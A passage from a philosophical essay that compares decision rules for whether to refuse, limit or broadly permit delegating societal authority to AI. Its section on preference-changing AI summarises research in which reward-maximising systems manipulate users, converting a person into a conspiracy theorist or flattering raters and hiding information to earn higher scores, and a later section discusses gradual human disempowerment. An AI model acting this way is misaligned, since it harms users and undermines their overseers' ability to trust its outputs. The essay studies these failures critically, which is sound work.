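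Lowering the G scores by 80 implies that someone who holds G and has to live without delegation is worse off than someone who holds B and has lost control of their society. Nothing in either person's preferences rules this out, though it may be hard to believe. Maximin already switches to limited delegation once the G scores fall by more than 10 points, and it switches to broad delegation once they fall by more than 70.

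Giving refusal a score of 40 in both columns makes maximin recommend it, whatever unit we use for G, because B ranks refusal first and every other option therefore scores below 40 under B. Anyone who uses maximin to defend refusal therefore has to defend the claim that people who hold G would be no worse off without delegation than people who hold B.

Moving the zero point of one set of scores is sure to leave the expected-value ranking unchanged only if p, the chance of coming to hold those values, is the same for every option. Pettigrew (2018) shows in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that when the options affect which values you end up with, the scores need a common zero as well as a common unit. Suppose again that people have a 0.3 chance of coming to hold G under limited delegation and a 0.8 chance under broad delegation. With the original scores, limited delegation is worth 42 and broad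 delegation 80. Lowering the G scores by 80 takes 24 points off limited delegation and 64 off broad delegation, leaving 18 and 16, so limited delegation becomes the better option.

### Comparing levels and comparing gains

Economists met the same problem when they tried to rank policies that affect people differently. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) follows a suggestion by Amartya Sen and examines what a planner can do with different kinds of comparison. Comparing *levels* lets the planner say whether one person is better off than another, while comparing *units* lets the planner say whether one person gains more from a policy than another loses.

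Their theorems start from three conditions:

1. The ranking of two policies depends only on how people value those two.
2. If a policy is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it ranks higher.
3. It makes no difference which person has which utility.

If the planner can compare units but not levels, the only rule that meets all three conditions is to add up everyone's utilities. If the planner can compare levels but not units, adding two mild conditions leaves only *leximin*, which is maximin with ties broken by comparing the next worst-off people, and so on. Kevin Roberts later published more general results.

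If the planner can't compare people at all, the first two conditions lead to Kenneth Arrow's result that one person must be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. If G and B replace the people, a chooser who refuses to compare them must either let one of them decide everything or give up one of the conditions.

This substitution is fairly natural because d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted their theorem about sums from John Milnor's theorem about decisions under uncertainty. The third condition treats all valuations alike, so in the running example it gives expected value with p fixed at 0.5. A chooser with evidence for some other p has a good reason to drop this condition. Minimax regret also needs comparable units, but it violates the first condition, since adding an option can change the ranking of the others.

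Maximin needs only a single ranking of the outcomes across both columns. If we replace every score in the original table with ten times its square root, 100 stays at 100 and 40 becomes about 63. The order of all six scores is the same, so maximin still recommends refusing. But at p = 0.6 the expected values become about 63 for refusing, 72 for limited delegation and 60 for broad delegation, so broad delegation drops from first place to last.

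Maximin seems to have no real advantage here in needing less information. To use it, you have to know whether people who hold G and lack delegation are better or worse off than people who hold B and have it. That is probably no easier to learn than how much each would gain or lose. D'Aspremont and Gevers also reject the argument that maximin needs less information, because they think the advantage is illusory once you allow any comparisons between people.

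### Can one person's earlier and later selves share a scale?

Pettigrew hopes that the problem is easier within one life. He goes through several ways of putting two selves on one scale.

Harsanyi's method for comparing people is to imagine being each of them. You ask whether you would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and your answers place Ben and Camille on one scale. To do this for your future self, you would have to imagine having its values, and Paul argues that you can't do that in a transformative choice.

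Another method, the *zero-one rule*, gives each self's worst possible outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. Pettigrew objects that this lets people change the value of their lives by daydreaming. He imagines a man called Michael who keeps thinking of more horrifying things that could happen. Each new horror gets the score of 0, which raises the scores of other outcomes, such as eating lemon ice cream.

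The effect on maximin is worse. Suppose the three options include the best and worst outcomes under each valuation. The zero-one rule gives refusing, limited delegation and broad delegation scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 under G, and 1, 0.75 and 0 under B. Maximin recommends limited delegation. Now suppose people who hold B imagine a tyranny that nobody has proposed and that would have scored −160 on their original scale. The scores under B become 1, 0.95 and 0.8, and maximin recommends broad delegation as the cautious choice.

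A third method uses *fixed points*, meaning outcomes that both selves value equally. Two of them are enough to match the scales, just as two thermometers can be matched using the freezing and boiling points of water. Jacob Ross suggested this for comparing moral theories. It seems promising for one person, because some of your tastes presumably stay the same however much you change.

Pettigrew uses the example of Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation, and knows that police work would make her value conformity more. Her feelings about chocolate and vanilla ice cream won't change, but these aren't two fixed points, because a complete outcome includes her career as well as her dessert, and she will value every complete outcome differently once she cares more about conformity. Considering the ice cream alone doesn't help, because the value of "eating chocolate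 ice cream" is an average over the lives in which she might eat it, and once she has joined the police, she is a police officer in all of them.

The same difficulty arises with delegation. A person might care about good dental care equally under G and under B, but every complete outcome also specifies who runs society, and G and B differ on that. At most, we can say that better dental care *adds* the same amount of value under each, which gives the two scales a common unit but not a common zero.

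Pettigrew's own proposal is to match intervals. He thinks a person can sometimes tell that the change in how much they value one outcome is as large as the gap between two outcomes on a single scale. If $U_0$ is the earlier utility function and $U_1$ the later one, such a judgment has the form

$$U_0(o_1)-U_0(o_2)=U_0(o_2)-U_1(o_2)$$

This determines the later value of $o_2$ given the earlier scale, and a second judgment about a different pair of outcomes determines the rest.

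For instance, suppose someone has moved from B to G. They judge that refusing has become worse for them by 30 points, the amount by which broad delegation used to be worse than limited delegation. They also judge that broad delegation has become better by 40 points, the amount by which refusing used to be better than broad delegation. Under G, refusing is then worth 10 and broad delegation 40. Limited delegation is halfway between them, at 25. With these scores, limited delegation is best both under maximin and in expected value at p = 0.6.

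This is the most workable of the methods, but the people best placed to make such judgments have already changed and still remember how they used to feel. Nobody has yet lived in a society that delegates broadly, and anyone who had would need to remember their old values accurately after years of influence from the systems they were judging.

Another response avoids the comparison by scoring every outcome with the chooser's current preferences. According to Villiger's 2024 survey, Yoaav Isaacs holds that in standard decision theory people choose by their current preferences alone, so a transformative choice is just one with a lot of uncertainty. But someone who now holds B would have to decide how much they care that people who come to hold G get what they want, and their current preferences may not settle that.

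### When the choice produces the approval

The two columns of the running example assume that the chooser discovers their later values, but the choice may instead produce those values. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) gives the example of parents who come to prefer having had the child they had. They could not have had that preference beforehand, and they would have formed a different preference if they had had a different child.

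Suppose that living under broad delegation makes people approve of it, whatever they would otherwise have come to value, so that it scores 80 in both columns. Maximin now recommends broad delegation, since its worst score is 80, compared with 40 for refusing and 30 for limited delegation. Minimax regret and expected value recommend it too, because 80 is the highest score in each column.

But if people's present values resemble B, broad delegation is worth 0 to them and is certain to lead to the outcome they most want to avoid. The more thoroughly a system changes people's values in its own favour, the safer it looks by their later values. How much weight present and future selves deserve is a further moral question, but nobody can identify the worst outcome without partly answering it.

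People can also end up approving of whichever option they chose. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid that risk, and she would much prefer to wait. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love that particular child so much that she would not exchange them for any other. She would presumably feel the same about a child she had by waiting, so being glad afterwards is a poor reason for conceiving now. Similarly, a society that refuses to delegate might come to cherish self-government and score refusing at 80 as well.

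Other choices leave the chooser with values that favour whichever option she rejected. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

### Adaptive preferences and real improvements

Philosophers have long distrusted approval that arises because people have no alternative. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences formed this way *adaptive*. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), discusses women who put up with abuse or unequal pay because they have learned to expect nothing better. If we judged their situation only by their satisfaction, we would have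 little reason to change it.

Broad delegation could produce sour grapes on a large scale, because people who can't easily take their authority back have a motive to stop wanting it. Nussbaum's solution is to judge lives by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, which includes taking part in political decisions. By that standard, people who lose self-government are worse off even if none of them mind. The table would then have one column, but somebody would have to defend the list to people who hold G.

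One reply is that some changes in values are improvements. Villiger cites evidence that people with serious conditions such as paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people imagine it would be. Some of this difference may be adaptation in Elster's sense. But the patients also know what their lives are like, which healthy people can only guess. A healthy person who used maximin with their present values might give up a great deal to avoid a life they would have found quite good.

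People sometimes want their own values to change. In an example of Pettigrew's, Giang values seriousness in everything and has no time for frivolity, but he would like to care about frivolity a little more and expects that seeing his friend Gail will have this effect. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that some institutions shape preferences deliberately, as when schools teach tolerance and fairness or doctors treat addiction.

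A cautious chooser could apply maximin to present and later values together and reject broad delegation because it scores 0 by present values, even if it scores 80 by later ones. But under this rule, a low score by present values can rule out an option no matter how well it scores by later ones, and Giang's case shows that a person may not want that.

It would help to know how a change in values came about. Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning, partly because a preference that merely reflects what is available tends to reverse when the options change. Under limited delegation, a hospital network could run a rough test by giving scheduling back to its staff for three months and seeing whether they still preferred the AI system. Under broad delegation, this test would be hardest to run when people most needed it, because nobody could take over from the system.

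### AI systems that change the preferences they serve

The same problem affects the design of AI systems. Developers usually train a system to satisfy one fixed set of preferences, although people's preferences change and the system can influence them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that preferences are fixed and examine what follows.

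A Markov decision process is a standard model in which a system takes a series of actions and collects a reward for each. In one version, the reward depends on a person's current state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. The reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and ending up in situation $s_{t+1}$ is $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The same action can therefore score differently under two states of mind, and the model includes no rule for choosing which score to use.

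In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further one a reward of 100. If the system maximises Bob's reward as he experiences it at each moment, and plans at least three steps ahead, it will always choose to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise:

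| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had without the system | It gives no credit for helping people's values improve beyond that |
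| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Some manipulation pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A single one chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

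Final reward corresponds to judging by later values, and Carroll and colleagues say it places no limits on how the system may influence people. They think the usual training of chatbots on human ratings resembles it, because people rate an answer after reading it. A system can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

Initial reward corresponds to judging by present values, and it can still leave a reason to change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he comes to wish it would stop.

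Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help. A system that looks only one step ahead won't convert Bob, because converting him loses 100 points at once and brings gains only later. But it will still show people clickbait, which pleases them now and loses their trust later. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases with two states of mind, that a system maximising real-time reward will influence someone if doing so raises the long-run average reward and the system plans far enough ahead.

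ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, is the definition closest to a precautionary rule. A way of acting π passes only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Among the options that pass, the system picks one that no other improves on for some preferences without being worse for others. If refusing counts as doing nothing in the running example, limited delegation fails because it scores 30 under B and refusing scores 40. Broad delegation fails by more, so only refusing is left. This rule needs no common scale, because it compares each option with refusing separately under each valuation. Lowering the G scores by 80 or multiplying them by 0.4 doesn't change the answer. But because the rule never weighs gains under one valuation against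 losses under another, a one-point loss under B outweighs any gain under G.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight definitions either allow unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is a set of small invented examples, which show that each definition fails somewhere but not how often it would fail in practice. They assume that the system knows everyone's possible preferences and how they change, so better data would not remove the difficulty. They also note that Bob's story can be replaced with one in which the influence seems good, with all the numbers unchanged. A rule based only on the scores therefore could not distinguish the two stories.

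They are cautiously optimistic all the same, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD is too conservative. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns *inner coherence*, meaning how far someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values support one another. The system may cause only so much conflict between them. Another is *reflective endorsement*. If τ is the whole course of events and $\theta_T$ is the person's final set of preferences, the limit is

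$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed.

This second limit has the same weakness as final reward. If broad delegation makes everyone approve of it, they will look back with little dissatisfaction, and the limit will allow it. The coherence limit may not prevent it either, because people who no longer care about self-government feel no conflict between that value and their comfort. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and distorting people's beliefs, and their proposal would have to rely mainly on these to prevent such delegation. They present the proposal as a sketch, and its value depends on whether anyone can define manipulation without first deciding which changes in values are acceptable.

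*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the pattern of social ties and the differences between people, across whole populations rather than single users. Those differences matter for broad delegation because if a whole society's values change together, there may be nobody left who judges the result by the old ones. A person who changes alone has friends who have stayed the same and can point out the change.

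## Is refusing to delegate the safe option?

In the running example, maximin, gamma-maximin and ParetoUD can all recommend refusing, and each verdict depends on refusing having a score of 40 under valuation B. Refusing also scores 40 under G, so it is the only option whose value the chooser knows in advance. This certainty may be the least realistic part of the table, because a society can't keep everything else the same just by turning AI down.

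### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent because most decisions carry risks on every side. He made the case in detail in an earlier article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He targets a strong version, which requires regulators to act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and acting is expensive. But both regulation and inaction can create such risks. The strong principle therefore forbids strict regulation, inaction and everything in between, so Sunstein concludes that it gives no guidance.

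Suppose the hospital network applies the strong principle. Broad delegation might lead to treatment errors that staff can no longer spot. If the network refuses to delegate, tired doctors may keep missing diagnoses that an AI system would have caught. Limited delegation carries some of both risks, so the principle forbids all three options.

Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they look at some of the risks and ignore others. They mind losing what they have more than they mind missing a gain. They assume nature is harmless, fear whatever comes easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Governments are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, and less cautious about mad cow disease. A manager who remembers a news story about an AI error, but not last month's ordinary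 mistakes, will think precaution obviously favours refusing to delegate.

The usual reply is to confine the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin only where Rawls's three conditions hold and the outcomes are realistic. Daniel Steel also requires consistency, meaning that no version of the principle may justify a precaution that it would also forbid. Sunstein can accept much of this. In a short version of his argument from the Cato Institute, he points out that the strong principle isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage, and in *Laws of Fear* he defends an "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst risks.

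Restricting the principle in this way solves the problem only if at least one option carries no risk of catastrophe. Setting the catastrophe threshold at 10 ruled out only broad delegation, but that result depends on the assumption that refusing is safe.

### If other people delegate anyway

Suppose a country refuses to delegate while its neighbours and trading partners go ahead. Companies run by foreign AI systems come to dominate its markets, and its government has to respond to decisions it can't understand. Someone there who comes to hold B has lost much of the control they care about without getting the benefits of delegation. Refusing might then score 20 under B instead of 40.

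| Option | If you come to hold valuation G | If you come to hold valuation B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 40 | **20** |
| Limited delegation | 70 | 30 |
| Broad delegation | 100 | 0 |

The worst outcomes are now 20 for refusing, 30 for limited delegation and 0 for broad delegation, so maximin recommends limited delegation instead of refusing. Refusing is worse than limited delegation under both valuations, so no credence in G could justify it. The best available score under B is now 30, which reduces the largest regret for broad delegation from 40 to 30, and limited and broad delegation tie under minimax regret.

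Gamma-maximin is even more sensitive to the score for refusing under B. With p, the credence in G, between 0.2 and 0.7, it recommended refusing because the lowest expected value of limited delegation was 38, less than that of refusing. Gamma-maximin switches to limited delegation once the score for refusing under B drops below 37.5, whereas maximin switches only below 30.

Sunstein's problem also arises for principles that apply only to catastrophes. If scores below 25 are catastrophic, such a principle forbids both refusing and broad delegation, leaving only limited delegation. If scores below 35 are catastrophic, it forbids all three options.

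A defender of refusal could object that foreign AI systems would also harm a country that delegates a little. If limited delegation fell from 30 to below 20 under B, maximin would again recommend refusing. So the argument needs a reason to think that other countries' choices do more damage to countries that refuse than to those that delegate a little. One possible reason is that people who make limited use of AI keep understanding it and can defend themselves better. But a country that depends on foreign suppliers for its limited delegation might be more exposed than one that refused, and nobody has good evidence either way.

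The objection from other people's choices is also weaker when the chooser can influence those choices. A hospital network can do little about whether its competitors delegate, but a large country might persuade others to refuse as well, in which case the original score of 40 might be about right.

### Protecting whatever is already in place

The inertia rule allows a change only if the alternative is better at every probability in the range considered. A society that starts by refusing may see this as cautious, but the rule can also keep broad delegation in place. Suppose a society already delegates broadly, the original scores apply, and p is between 0.3 and 0.7. Refusing is better than broad delegation only when p is below 0.4, and limited delegation is better than broad delegation only when p is below 0.5. Neither is better throughout the range, so the society keeps delegating broadly.

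| Arrangement already in place | p from 0.3 to 0.7 | p from 0.2 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Move to limited | Stay |
| Limited delegation | Stay | Stay |
| Broad delegation | Stay | Stay |

With the wider range, the rule keeps whichever of the three arrangements already exists, because knowing less about p makes it harder to justify switching.

The rule can also turn a temporary mistake into a lasting one. Suppose an encouraging survey narrows the range for p from between 0.3 and 0.7 to between 0.55 and 0.7. If p doesn't depend on the option, a society following the rule will then move from limited to broad delegation. A year later, researchers find that the survey was badly designed, and the range goes back to 0.3 to 0.7. The society now has the same evidence it started with, but under the rule it should keep broad delegation.

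It may also be unclear which arrangement is the status quo. Jacob Nebel notes in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that different outcomes can count as the status quo by different criteria. For example, a Coca-Cola drinker might want to keep the brand or the taste. Bostrom and Ord, in *The Reversal Test* (2006), distinguish the present state of affairs from what will happen if nobody intervenes.

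These can all differ once AI is in wide use. In the hospital network, the written rules may require managers to make every decision, but in practice managers may approve nearly everything the AI system proposes. If nobody intervenes, the system may be running the budget in five years. The status quo is therefore refusal under the written rules, close to broad delegation in current practice, and broad delegation if the present trend continues. With p between 0.3 and 0.7, the inertia rule recommends limited delegation in the first case and broad delegation in the other two.

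Whoever describes the status quo can therefore settle the question without arguing about p or the scores. A company selling AI systems would like to say that delegation has already happened and that its critics are proposing a risky change. The written rules are a better starting point in one respect, because somebody had the authority to adopt them. But the organisation may no longer work the way they describe, and going back would be a change with its own risks.

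### The reversal test

There is plenty of evidence that people favour an arrangement because they already have it. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their unreliable supply and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one. If two similar societies made different decisions about AI, each might likewise be content with its own.

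Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse should consider whether reducing it would make things better. If they think that would make things worse too, they need to explain why the present amount is best. Bostrom and Ord argue that a quantity that can take many values usually has only a few local optima, meaning points from which a small change in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if we were at one of them. They apply the test to people who oppose raising human intelligence but wouldn't want to lower it either.

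For delegation, the reversal test is applied to how much authority AI systems have. A hospital board that opposes both expanding AI scheduling and cutting it back should explain why the current level is better than either. The same applies to a society that already delegates broadly and doesn't want to change.

Bostrom and Ord accept that such explanations sometimes succeed. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching could cost more than it is worth. Risk can also be a good reason to reject a change, but only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or humour. The example shows that surprises can be good, but it has the same weakness as the testimony of Paul's vampires, because the change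 produced the people who now call it an improvement.

In the running example, someone who favours limited delegation can easily answer the test. At p = 0.4, limited delegation is worth 46 and the other two options are worth 40 each, so delegating either more or less would be worse. Bostrom and Ord also say that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of parameter values is more likely to contain an optimum. The test is therefore a stronger challenge to someone who opposes a slight increase in AI scheduling than to someone who opposes broad delegation.

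Bostrom and Ord also offer a *double reversal test*, meant to deal with transition costs and risk. In their example, a poison in the water supply will make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the damage. Surely we should use the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were originally. Nobody would think we should add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

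A similar story about delegation is less convincing. Suppose a hospital network loses many of its managers to an epidemic and lets AI systems take over their work. It could later hire new managers but decides to leave the AI systems in charge. This decision doesn't show that delegation would have been a good idea without the epidemic. The network may prefer the old arrangement and still find that rebuilding it costs too much, or its staff may have come to hold G. The argument works in the poison case because not adding poison is obviously right by the values people had all along.

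### Keeping what already has value

Favouring the status quo may also be reasonable in itself. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defends conservatism, a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. On this view, we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not only for the amount of value it contains.

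Nebel illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later gets ten new ones and twice as many animals as before. However good the replacements are, Job has reason to wish that his first family had lived. Nebel argues that Cohen's principle can make it fully rational to prefer the status quo. The principle also gives people who oppose changing human intelligence a partial answer to the reversal test, because a change in either direction might destroy ways of life that have value now.

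The principle protects existing things only if they are valuable. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. The fact that people already drive on the left doesn't seem to be a reason to refuse. The principle also doesn't support preserving injustice, and even where it applies, a large enough improvement can outweigh it.

Self-government is a plausible candidate for protection, since it is a practice that people value for its own sake and have built up over centuries. Suppose we add c points to refusing for preserving it, and half as many to limited delegation for preserving part of it. At p = 0.6, the options are worth:

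- refusing: 40 + c
- limited delegation: 54 + 0.5c
- broad delegation: 60

Limited delegation is best when c is between 12 and 28, and refusing is best only when c is above 28. Cohen's view therefore gives some support to caution, but a modest preference for existing practices favours limited delegation over refusing.

Critics doubt that the bias should count at all. One writes on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera* (2008) that our attachment to the people we love distorts our preferences in a fortunate way, and that Cohen wrongly turns this distortion into a principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who judges choices by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating a thing's history as part of its value. On that account, the history of self-government would simply be part of the score for refusing.

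The harder problem for opponents of delegation is that Cohen's principle supports refusing only for people who haven't yet delegated. After decades of broad delegation, people will have friendships, arts and customs that depend on it, and some of these will be valuable. The principle would then give them a reason to keep delegating. Nebel argues that it may be reasonable to have preferences that reverse in this way, preferring x to y when one has x, and y to x when one has y.

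### The cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that waiting is dangerous. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In his view, critics who compare developing it to Russian roulette forget that people are already dying without it.

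His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 more years to live on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

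This holds whenever x is below about 97%. If success would bring only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit is about 33%.

Waiting can make the launch safer, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Let $p_0$ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and let it shrink at a constant rate r as safety research advances. If $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), the expected years of life from launching at time t are

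$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\frac{1-p_0e^{-rt}}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, multiplied by the life expectancy afterwards. The best waiting times include:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
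| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study that system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. In one version of the model, with a 20% risk and a system that is ready today, the best pause is 1.3 years.

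The results depend heavily on the model's *person-affecting* perspective, Bostrom's term for considering only people who exist now. In the model, the loss of all future generations therefore doesn't make extinction any worse. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that societies shouldn't make decisions on this basis. The reply was that most governments use an even narrower one, since they care little about people in other countries, let alone people who might live thousands of years from now. Even if that describes governments accurately, it doesn't show that they are right.

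The 97% limit also assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he gives later years less weight, his recommended waits get somewhat longer. Buchak's risk function makes a larger difference. If we treat each life expectancy as a guaranteed length of life and use r(p) = p², as before, the limit falls from 97% to about 83%. If success brings only 20 extra years, it falls from 33% to about 18%. These are still high risks to accept, and they depend on superintelligence extending life as much as Bostrom assumes. In his working paper, he calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, but in the version he posted online he calls this "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

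Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, though he doesn't recommend any particular policy. For example, development might move to less careful countries, or a temporary pause might become permanent. Governments might also need such strong powers to enforce a pause that the world would become more totalitarian. Someone who holds B would count that as a loss of self-government, which is another way refusing could score below 40.

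He asks when to develop superintelligence, not how much authority to give AI systems. People could use a very capable system to design medicines while still deciding how hospitals spend their money, or they could give wide authority to much weaker systems. His model also uses a fixed standard to measure outcomes in years and quality of life, so it leaves out the possibility that people live for centuries and come to regret losing control.

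People who hold B also want to stay alive, so if the original score of 40 for refusing left out deaths that AI could have prevented, refusing should score lower under both valuations. Deducting 15 points would bring it down to 25, below the 30 that limited delegation scores under B, and maximin would again choose limited delegation. This assumes that limited delegation is enough to get the medical benefits, which seems likely for new drugs, since regulators and doctors could still decide which ones to approve and prescribe.

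## Which rules favour refusing, limiting or permitting broad delegation to AI?

The table below shows what each rule recommends given the running example's original scores. Rules that need a single credence use p = 0.6 for coming to hold valuation G, and rules that work with a range use p from 0.3 to 0.7. The last column gives one change that would alter each recommendation, and the option the rule would then recommend.

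| Rule | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Broad | p below 0.5: limited |
| Maximin | Refusing | Refusing scores below 30 under B: limited |
| Minimax regret | Limited | People who refuse never come to hold G: refusing |
| Hurwicz's rule, weight of 0.6 on the worst outcome | Limited | Weight above 0.75: refusing |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | Limited | p below 0.5: refusing |
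| E-admissibility | Limited or broad | Range starts at 0.2: all three |
| Gamma-maximin | Limited | Range starts at 0.2: refusing |
| Inertia rule, starting from refusal | Limited | Society already delegates broadly: broad |
| Catastrophe first, line at 10 | Limited | Line at 35: refusing |
| Stewart's rule | Limited | p known to be exactly 0.6: broad |
| Approval voting, minimum of 45 | Limited | Minimum of 55: broad |
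| Grant and Quiggin's modified precaution | Limited | Backing out costs 14 points or more: refusing |
| ParetoUD | Refusing | Refusing scores below 30 under B: limited |

Nine of the thirteen rules recommend limited delegation. This is weaker support than it looks, because all the rules use the same invented scores, which are unusually favourable to limited delegation. Limited delegation scores 70 under G and 30 under B, while a coin toss between refusing and broad delegation would average 70 under G and 20 under B. The extra ten points under B represent how much people who mind losing control value human review and being able to reverse the delegation. Without those points, gamma-maximin, the inertia rule, Stewart's rule and Buchak's rule would all recommend refusing.

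Evidence can help only with the entries in the last column that are matters of fact, such as how likely people are to come to hold G and how people who hold B would fare in a society that refused. The chooser has to decide the others, such as how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe.

### How delegation could change what people value

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. They reason that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. About 60% of US national income goes to labour and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have to employ people and sell them things they want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. If AI systems do most of this work,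 institutions can neglect people without much harm to themselves. States funded by oil revenue already tend to answer less to their citizens than states funded by taxes.

Competition pushes companies and states to delegate more to AI. Having people check every decision makes a company slower and more expensive to run, and a state that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to use one institution to control another can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone else with the money, citizens come to depend on the state for income while the state no longer depends on their taxes.

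The part of the argument that concerns values is about culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their communities tended to die out too. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could spread ideas without this check, and faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones. Kulveit and colleagues add in a footnote that culture also shapes what people want, which makes it harder to say whether a culture serves them. They point out that the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. Valuation B rests on a similar ideal of self-government, so a change in culture could leave few people who hold B.

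This argument affects the scores as well as p. In the worst cases that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because they have no way to demand a share of it. Someone who holds G would then be badly off too, so broad delegation would be worth far less than 100 to them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which is highly unlikely because technology develops within a society. A failing economy, for example, might be unable to pay for the next generation of systems, though people might already have lost a good deal of control by then. These accounts rely mainly on economic reasoning and historical comparison, so they show how values might change but not how likely the change is.

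### What studies of AI use have found

There is some evidence that using AI makes people want to use it more. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), working with OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the month, the 981 participants in the final sample said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

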